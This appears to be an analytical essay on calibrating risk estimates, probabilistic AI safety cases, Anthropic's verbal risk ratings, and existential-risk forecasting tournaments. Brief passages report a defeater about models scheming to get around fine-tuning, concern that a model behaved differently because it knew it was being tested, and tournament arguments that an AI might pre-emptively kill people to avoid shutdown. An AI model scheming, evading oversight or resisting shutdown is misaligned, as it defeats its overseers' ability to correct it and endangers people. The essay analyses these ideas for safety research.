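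Larger models give better calibrated intervals, but these are still too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 less than 10%. More reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

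Language models did much better on forecasts of news events. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions and let them search older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate, 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. Some questions may have been too easy. One asks for the confirmed death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash, which happened before the cutoff for the articles the models could search.

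The hit rate was also lower for large answers. It was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues suspected the same weakness in people. It matters for risk models that multiply numbers of attacks by dollar amounts in the millions. Without a stated confidence level, GPT-5.4 gave narrower ranges, and its hit rate fell from 75% to 68%.

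Evidence on newer models is less direct. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested how well AI agents could work out from synthetic data sets how strongly one thing affects another. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, more than any other model. Several models with lower pass rates, including GLM 5.3, did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a combined score for numerical answers, which penalizes intervals that miss the true value. These gaps were smaller than the variation between GPT-6 Astra's runs. The score also does not measure how often intervals contain the true value, so it does not show whether any model's intervals were calibrated.

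### Cautious probabilities and narrow ranges

Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but they are often underconfident on yes-or-no forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system that performed as well as superforecasters on a standard benchmark. They found that language models tend to move their answers towards 50%, for example giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. They correct this by pushing every forecast away from 50%. One common version of this correction raises the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%.

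*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent calculated from past elections that about 1.34 million would, but called the calculation unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million voted. Schwarz's company found this case by auditing 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so it does not show how common such errors are.

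Newer evidence is mixed. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), all four agents were underconfident, since the teams they favoured won more often than their probabilities implied. But favourites at that tournament also did better than the betting odds implied, so part of this may be luck. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), pushing forecasts away from 50% made them slightly worse, raising the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. In *rTaste* (2026), agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high on average, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low.

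Like the Canadian intelligence analysts, a language model can be underconfident when forecasting events and still give ranges for quantities that are too narrow. So a good record on yes-or-no forecasts is not a reason to trust its range for the number of attackers.

Researchers can use conformal prediction to correct intervals that are too narrow, if they have enough similar questions with known answers. Suppose a language model has answered 99 such questions. For each question, the researchers divide the distance between the model's best guess and the true answer by the width of its interval. They then take the 95th smallest of the 99 results. If that is 2.5, they extend each new interval to 2.5 times its original width on either side of the best guess. An interval of 40 to 60 around a guess of 50 becomes 0 to 100.

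The new intervals will contain the truth at least 95% of the time on average if the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to find the correction and the rest to test it, and coverage rose to near 95% in most cases. The exchangeability assumption limits how SaferAI could use this method, because it could collect the language model's errors on past ransomware statistics but would have no reason to expect errors of the same size on questions about AI that does not yet exist.

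### Small steps or the total risk

SaferAI asked its experts about smaller parts of the problem instead of the total damage. Murray and colleagues argue that each smaller question is easier to think about and can be matched to a benchmark that tests the relevant skill. They add that the answers show which step holds attackers back, which is where better defences would help most.

Murray and colleagues also give reasons against splitting an attack's chance of success into steps. Experts often know how frequently attacks succeed without knowing how they succeed, and asking for the overall chance directly lets them use that knowledge. A list of steps will leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed, and SaferAI's calculations give those ways zero probability. Different experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that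 could happen. As a compromise, Murray and colleagues split the chance into steps and stop where there are data on an outcome but not on how attackers achieve it.

Splitting a question helps only if it reduces the individual errors enough to offset their accumulation. Multiplying four factors with independent, calibrated threefold ranges gives a ninefold range for the total. If the experts could give a narrower calibrated range for the total directly, it would be better to ask for that. A small bias that affects every step also compounds quickly. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it succeeds about 35% of the time. An expert who puts every step at 80% gets 11%, less than a third of the true figure.

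Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where the 22 experts were sceptical of very detailed risk models. The experts worried that more detail would give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and saw value in combining several rough sources to get at least the order of magnitude right. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same defence reduces it most in all of them, that may be enough for some decisions.

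Neither side has shown that its kind of question produces better-calibrated ranges for AI risk, and Rae and Alexander found only mixed evidence that breaking problems into parts improves forecasts in general. To help answer this, researchers could ask one group of experts for next year's total ransomware losses and another for the separate factors, then compare the two groups' hit rates over several years and countries. This would still be difficult because, as the workshop participants noted, sources differ widely in the damage they report.

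Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, call calibration against ground truth a key unresolved challenge for estimates by language models. They add that comparing these estimates with those of human experts is not enough to establish calibration, because expert groups disagree and their own accuracy is uncertain. Calibration is even harder to check for catastrophic attacks, because the outcomes that could validate a risk model are the ones it is meant to help prevent.

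They suggest partial checks in the meantime, such as reviewing one component at a time or changing the inputs to see which affect the result most. These checks can reveal mistakes and show where better data would help. They cannot replace counting how often the true values fall within the experts' ranges, because the same inputs could matter most even if every range were far too narrow.

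## A frontier AI safety case with a probability on each claim

SaferAI's experts estimated how much damage attackers could do with AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much to trust the argument that the model is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to express that trust as a number by putting a probability on each claim in part of a safety case and calculating how likely the conclusion was to be true.

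The safety case starts from a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for an inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm, in this case cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on two other claims, that the model would not give attackers significant extra help with known kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

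Nobody can test a model for attacks that no one has thought of, so the second claim depends on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and withdrawing the model in time. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical version, the developer can detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. A separate branch of the argument is that the attack would cause less than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no past attack of a new kind has caused more in the seven days after its detection.

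### Seven probabilities

The seven-day claim requires the developer to detect every new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days of detection, and withdraw the model within one day of finding that it is no longer safe. Each of these claims has evidence and a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For withdrawal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembles real conditions. Barrett and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration:

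| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Withdrawal within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh probability, 80%, belongs to a side-claim that the three steps follow each other without delay.

The low figures partly reflect defeaters, which are stated reasons to think that a claim is false, that its evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim. One defeater here is that some new kinds of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep a system online have ignored shutdown protocols. Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. It requires a team to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with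 it, or show that the remaining doubt is minor. Until then, the claim and everything that depends on it count as unsupported.

Barrett and colleagues combined the seven probabilities in two ways. The product rule multiplies them, which is correct if the claims are independent:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17

The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts each claim's probability from 1 to get its doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which gives a confidence of −0.5, and Barrett and colleagues round this up to zero. The rule gives a lower limit on confidence however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues describe this rule as also assuming independence, but it doesn't need that assumption.

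For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven probabilities, if equal, must be 99.27% under the product rule (0.95^(1/7)) or 99.29% under the sum of doubts (1 − 0.05/7). Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to justify about 99.3% for any of these claims, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of the safety case. An argument with 50 such probabilities would need about 99.9% for each to reach the same confidence.

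They therefore recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as which defeater to investigate first. If refuting the defeater about undetected attacks raised the 60% to 85%, the overall figure would rise from 17% to 25%. If refuting the defeater about ignored protocols raised the withdrawal claim's 80% to 90%, the overall figure would rise only to 20%. Under the product rule, the other five probabilities don't affect this ranking, but how much the team expects each refutation to help does.

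### The cost of being slightly overconfident

Suppose a developer's experts give each of the seven claims a probability of 99.3%, but only 95% of the claims they rate this highly are true. The developer would calculate a 95% chance that all seven are true (0.993^7), but the actual chance would be about 70% (0.95^7). The argument would be about six times as likely to fail as the developer thinks.

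The 70% figure holds if the claims are independent. If one cause, such as an understaffed safety team, would make all seven false together, the chance that they are all true could be as high as 95%. If no two can be false together, it is 65%.

These are point probabilities, so interval coverage does not apply. Testing them means collecting many claims to which the same experts gave about 99.3% and counting how many turned out to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, and a safety team would need a similar record of past claims.

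The table shows how long that record would have to be, using the same 5% test as for the expert panels.

| Resolved claims | False claims needed to reject 99.3% | Chance of catching a judge whose claims are true 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 26% |
| 50 | 2 | 72% |
| 100 | 3 | 88% |
| 150 | 4 | 95% |

A developer would need 14 arguments of this size to collect about 100 resolved claims, and the claims would have to be independent. The developer would learn very little if all seven claims in one argument turned out to be true, since that would happen 70% of the time even with the overconfident experts.

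### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a way to obtain the probabilities. They had no time to recruit human experts, so they ran a Delphi study with a language model. Fifty copies of GPT-4o mini played 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The study stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. A copy can keep the same answer by ignoring the others, so this weighting doesn't necessarily favor accurate answers.

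They checked the method on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after 1 December 2023. The language model's training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have known the answers. Its probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus crowd and had a better calibration score, even though the crowd had seen more recent news. However, probabilities can be calibrated but uninformative, just as intervals can. For example, if 40% of the questions resolve as "yes", answering 40% every time is perfectly calibrated.

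The simulated experts tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues also put a 95% interval around each probability, calculated as if the probability came from ten observations. They chose the number ten themselves, so the width of the intervals does not reflect how accurate the simulated experts had been.

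Barrett and colleagues then asked the simulated experts how likely it was that each of the eight defeaters in the original template was valid. Seven got between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19%. Over ten repetitions, the answers had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, but copies of one language model share the same gaps in knowledge, so they can consistently make the same mistake.

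The Metaculus check is weak evidence about safety claims for two reasons. First, the simulated experts mostly gave moderate probabilities, and good calibration at 60% or 70% does not show that claims given 99.3% are true that often. Second, every Metaculus question in the check had a known answer, but developers may never learn whether monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, because an attack that nobody notices leaves no record of the miss. Barrett and colleagues think developers should, for now, use human experts, alone or together with language models.

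### New rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Under both rules, every added claim lowers the result, so confidence in the top claim is always very low, and a thorough argument scores worse than a sketchy one. The rules also treat another step that has to succeed the same as extra evidence for the same conclusion, which should raise confidence.

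In the new method, the analyst considers which doubts each claim removes. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two checks fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the claims cover separate hazards, the analyst takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. If each step depends on the one before, the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities, as SaferAI did for the steps of an attack. In every case, the analyst then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim.

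Bloomfield and Rushby apply the different rules to three claims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relation between the claims | Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, relation unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Steps in a sequence | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, the last two given earlier success | 76% |
| Separate hazards of equal weight | Average | 85% |
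| One claim removes every doubt that the others do | Highest value | 90% |
| Independent evidence for the same conclusion | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, depending on how the analyst thinks the claims are related. Perfectly calibrated probabilities on each claim would therefore not be enough to make the final figure reliable.

Bloomfield and Rushby also rework the example by Barrett and colleagues. Detection, revision and withdrawal happen in sequence, and the original claims already describe each step as following the one before. The right calculation is therefore 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. This uses the old product rule, and the result differs from the earlier 17% only because it leaves out the side-claim about delays. So the new method does not reduce the 99.3% that each part of this argument needs.

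Independent evidence could reduce this doubt. Two arguments that the company will withdraw the model in time, each with 92% confidence, would together give 99.4% if they were independent. But if the same doubts apply to both, the combined confidence stays at 92%. Pressure to keep a profitable model online could defeat both arguments, just as contaminated fuel could stop both of a reactor's generators. Overconfidence would also leave more doubt than calculated. If arguments given 92% confidence are right only 80% of the time, two independent arguments leave 4% doubt instead of 0.64%.

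Doubt about an argument also adds to the estimated risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

where P is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10^-7 if the argument is right, which is the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and 10^-4 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence, the overall risk is about 5 × 10^-6, or 50 times the limit. Even with 99.9% confidence, it is twice the limit.

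A developer could instead put the probability inside the claim, for example by arguing that the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is at most 1% a year. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to be confident in such a claim than in one that rules out unacceptable risk altogether. But the claim gives an interval for a probability, and nobody could tell from one year's outcome whether that interval is right.

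### Should safety cases have numbers at all?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods of quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that the methods' inventors usually gave examples instead of testing the methods in experiments or on historical cases.

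Graydon and Holloway also altered the inventors' examples and got implausible results. In one group of examples, overall confidence stayed high even when an argument had one very weak claim among many well-supported ones. In another, they averaged two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% and got 72.5%. When they split the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rose to 90.9%, although the evidence was the same. In a third, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

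Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because analysts calculate probabilities only after judging the argument logically sound. The analysts would already have rejected an argument with one very weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign should give less confidence than the whole campaign. In the hazard example, they multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, so the result falls from 76.5% to 0.009%.

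This answers the complaint about implausible arithmetic fairly well, though it relies on analysts to spot weak claims before they calculate anything. It does not answer the complaint about validation, because Bloomfield and Rushby do not test whether conclusions given 95% confidence are true 95% of the time. They present the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more work is needed. Many safety case practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of them and only one had a positive view.

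In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that most analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI. They mainly object that AI researchers use safety cases to justify a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. For example, aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not merely because test flights did not crash.

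They also criticize the template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues supply an argument, but all seven of its probabilities concern how the company would respond after release, not how it trained the model. Even if well calibrated, these probabilities would leave out much of what Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should cover.

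### What Anthropic's risk reports state

Anthropic's risk reports give their overall conclusions in words rather than as probabilities or intervals. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it called the same risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models kept the rating at "low" and attributed the August increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

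The August report sets out its misalignment argument as a series of claims, much like a safety case. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, this part is more formal than the parts on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Of the four claims that support this, two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely".

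Combining four weaker judgements into a stronger one is reasonable if they rest on different evidence. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 15% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30%. The combined doubt is 0.2% if the four doubts are independent, but 15% if they overlap completely. The reader might call 0.2% "very unlikely", but probably not 15%.

People can also disagree about a probability while using the same words for it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, during which officials understood "fair chance" differently. METR (2026) agreed in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it worried that Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model knew it was being tested. Two reviewers can agree on "very low" even if one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Reviewers can still criticise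 the reasoning behind a verbal rating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating.

### Claims that could be scored

Some claims in these arguments are about quantities a developer could measure. For example, testers could stage simulated attacks without warning the monitoring team and record how many hours the team takes to notice them. The developer could also time how long managers take to withdraw a model in unannounced drills, and how long staff take to revise a safety case after each real incident. It could count the harmful behaviours that its own tests missed and that outside reviewers find in the months after a release. METR found some minor ones in Opus 4.6.

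Experts could give 90% intervals for these quantities in advance, and about 20 results would be enough to expose severe overprecision. The intervals would also help set the probabilities in the safety case. Suppose an expert's 90% interval for the time to withdraw a model is 2 to 30 hours, and the logarithm of the time is normally distributed. The chance of withdrawing the model within a day is then about 92%. If the expert's 90% intervals are so narrow that they contain the truth only half the time, the chance is about 71%. To justify 99.3% with the original spread, the typical withdrawal time would have to be about three hours.

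By the zero-failure rule, a company would need about 430 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that it withdraws a model within a day at least 99.3% of the time. Managers also give up no real revenue in a drill, and testers can simulate only attacks they have already thought of. The company would still need expert judgement to support the side-claims that drills resemble real emergencies and that monitoring would notice something truly new.

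## Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI

Safety cases and risk models usually cover one AI system or one kind of attack. Some people also estimate the chance that AI will kill a large share or all of humanity, usually as a point probability, though no such event has ever happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the most thorough attempt to collect such estimates and compare them with the same people's accuracy on questions whose answers are known.

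### The 2022 tournament

The Institute recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Some of the 172 questions were about benchmark scores, energy prices and other outcomes in the next few years, and others were about the risk of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team summarized the arguments its members had made. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

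The tournament defined a catastrophe from AI as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the Institute gives these median estimates:

| | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
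| Extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times as high.

Participants who argued for low estimates said that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them, and that people would defend themselves. Those who argued for high estimates replied that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once. Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically,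 but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

Neither group was a random sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* note that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

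The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the Institute's employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 1,000, far more than the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100.

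### The questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
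| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, as the Hypermind crowd had a year earlier. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 based on the experts', so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one general advance could have produced all four. In that case, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest probability in each group's column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the results would favour the experts by only about 4 to 1.

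Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

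However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who gives 0.1% to each of ten such events will score almost the same as someone who gives 1%, so a good score on such questions is little evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are right.

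The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. With 169 people, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero is about ±0.15, so a strong relationship is unlikely. One side may still be much closer to the truth about extinction, but we cannot tell which from their scores so far.

For questions about quantities, the tournament's participants also gave probability intervals, through their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% points. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* examines forecasts by about 30 superforecasters of how much computing a dollar would buy by the end of 2024. The medians of their 5% and 95% points form a 90% interval for the group. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was already above this interval. Some forecasters had used outdated prices, and so predicted that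 computing would cost more in future than it already did. The forecast was poor, but one miss is little evidence about how often the group's intervals contain the true value.

Some of the median estimates also contradicted each other. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them were inconsistent.

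### Why waiting will not settle the dispute

Suppose someone in 2022 thought that the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were equally likely to be the right estimate of extinction risk by 2100. The probability of survival is 97% under the experts' estimate and 99.62% under the superforecasters', a ratio of 1.027. If humanity survives, the odds therefore move from 50:50 to about 50.7:49.3 in the superforecasters' favour. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take survival through about 112 such periods, each an independent trial.

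Extinction would shift the odds by about 8 to 1 in favour of the experts, but fewer than 5,000 people would survive to use that evidence. The estimates for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity are slightly easier to test against each other, because the odds would shift by 11% towards the superforecasters if none happened by 2100. The record of nuclear accidents is also sparse, but it covers thousands of reactor-years of operation.

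### What a range around such a number means

Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 10%. Nobody can observe that chance, so it isn't obvious what the expert is 90% sure of.

Many published intervals measure uncertainty about a group's median forecast, rather than uncertainty about the risk itself. The tournament's 95% confidence intervals for the total risk of extinction by 2100 look narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. But as a commenter on the Institute's announcement explains, they describe how much each group's median might have differed if other people from the same group had taken part. Quadrupling the number of participants would roughly halve the width, even if nobody knew any more about AI.

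A single judge's interval is more usefully read as a range within which the estimate would move with more evidence. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads for a coin they have tossed a thousand times, and a 50% chance of victory for a tennis player they have never heard of. One more toss would hardly change the first estimate, but seeing the player's record could move the second to 10% or 90%. Similarly, an expert who says "3%, with a range from 0.5% to 10%" may mean that the estimate will probably stay in that range after, say, five more years of research.

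If the interval is read as a range for the judge's later estimate, its top end is limited, because a coherent judge's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. A judge at 3% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 30% or higher, since 10% × 30% already equals 3%. If a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance above its top end, the top end can be at most 60%, since 5% × 60% is also 3%.

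An interval for a judge's own revised estimate can be tested. The judge can state the evidence and the date in advance, and an analyst can then count how often revised estimates fall inside the stated ranges. But this test measures only how well judges predict their own opinions, and those who refuse to change their minds will always stay inside their ranges. Few people in the tournament changed their minds.

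Someone who must make one decision now, with no chance to revise it, can ignore the range around a probability estimate. A firm 3% and an even chance that the right figure is 1% or 5% imply the same expected harm. The range matters when the decision can wait, because an estimate that might change a lot is a reason to pay for research first.

### Checking the conditions inside an estimate

People can often say how their estimate would change if an earlier event happened, and that event may be easy to check. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters had given such AI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Disagreement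 about the speed of progress therefore explains part of the gap between the groups, but most of the gap remains when both assume that the AI arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used shorter deadlines. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

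Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who holds both median views, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI reaches that level, must have given AI at most a 20% chance of reaching it, because 20% × 1.5% is 0.3%. On learning of the o3 result, that expert should raise the estimate for 2028 fivefold, to 1.5%, without waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs.

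Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

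Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, with a median of 16% among superforecasters and 40% among virologists. The reported percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people with language models, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.8%, so chance does not explain why the forecasts were too high. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

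The Active Site survey gives further reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. Its forecasters gave their first estimates after o3 had matched the virologists, yet their median was again 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak also covered those causing $1 trillion in damage. If the earlier panel's conditional estimate had been a good guide, the median might have been nearer 1.5%. However, the second panel was a different mix of people, and some may not have known about o3 or may have thought the test unimportant. Checking whether a condition has been met can show that one input to a risk estimate is out of date, but forecasters still have to judge how much the condition matters.

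### Using estimates that nobody can check

Scoring forecasts is the only direct way to measure accuracy, so one option is to give more weight to people with good records on the questions that can be scored. The results on AI progress favour the experts by a factor of at least 4, while survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.027. But the scored questions are hard to connect to extinction. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the Institute's announcement. Because the two groups' forecasts were so similar, the outcomes on such questions will not show which group is right about 2100.

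Better questions might help. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions that would be more informative about AI risk, and collected 75. But progress may be slow. In another project, people worried about AI and sceptics looked together for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their views. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

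Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts before outcomes are known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose randomly dividing highly accurate forecasters into teams and paying each team for predicting another team's median forecast. If all the forecasters expect the others to work hard and report their best guesses, each can best predict those guesses by working out the right answer. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on questions about 2100. Karger and colleagues say that skill at this task is correlated with ordinary accuracy in the short run, but they call the method an imperfect substitute that must prove its value.

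The tournament used a version of this method for forecasts beyond 2030, asking participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although the expert figure comes from only five people. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew, and that superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts.

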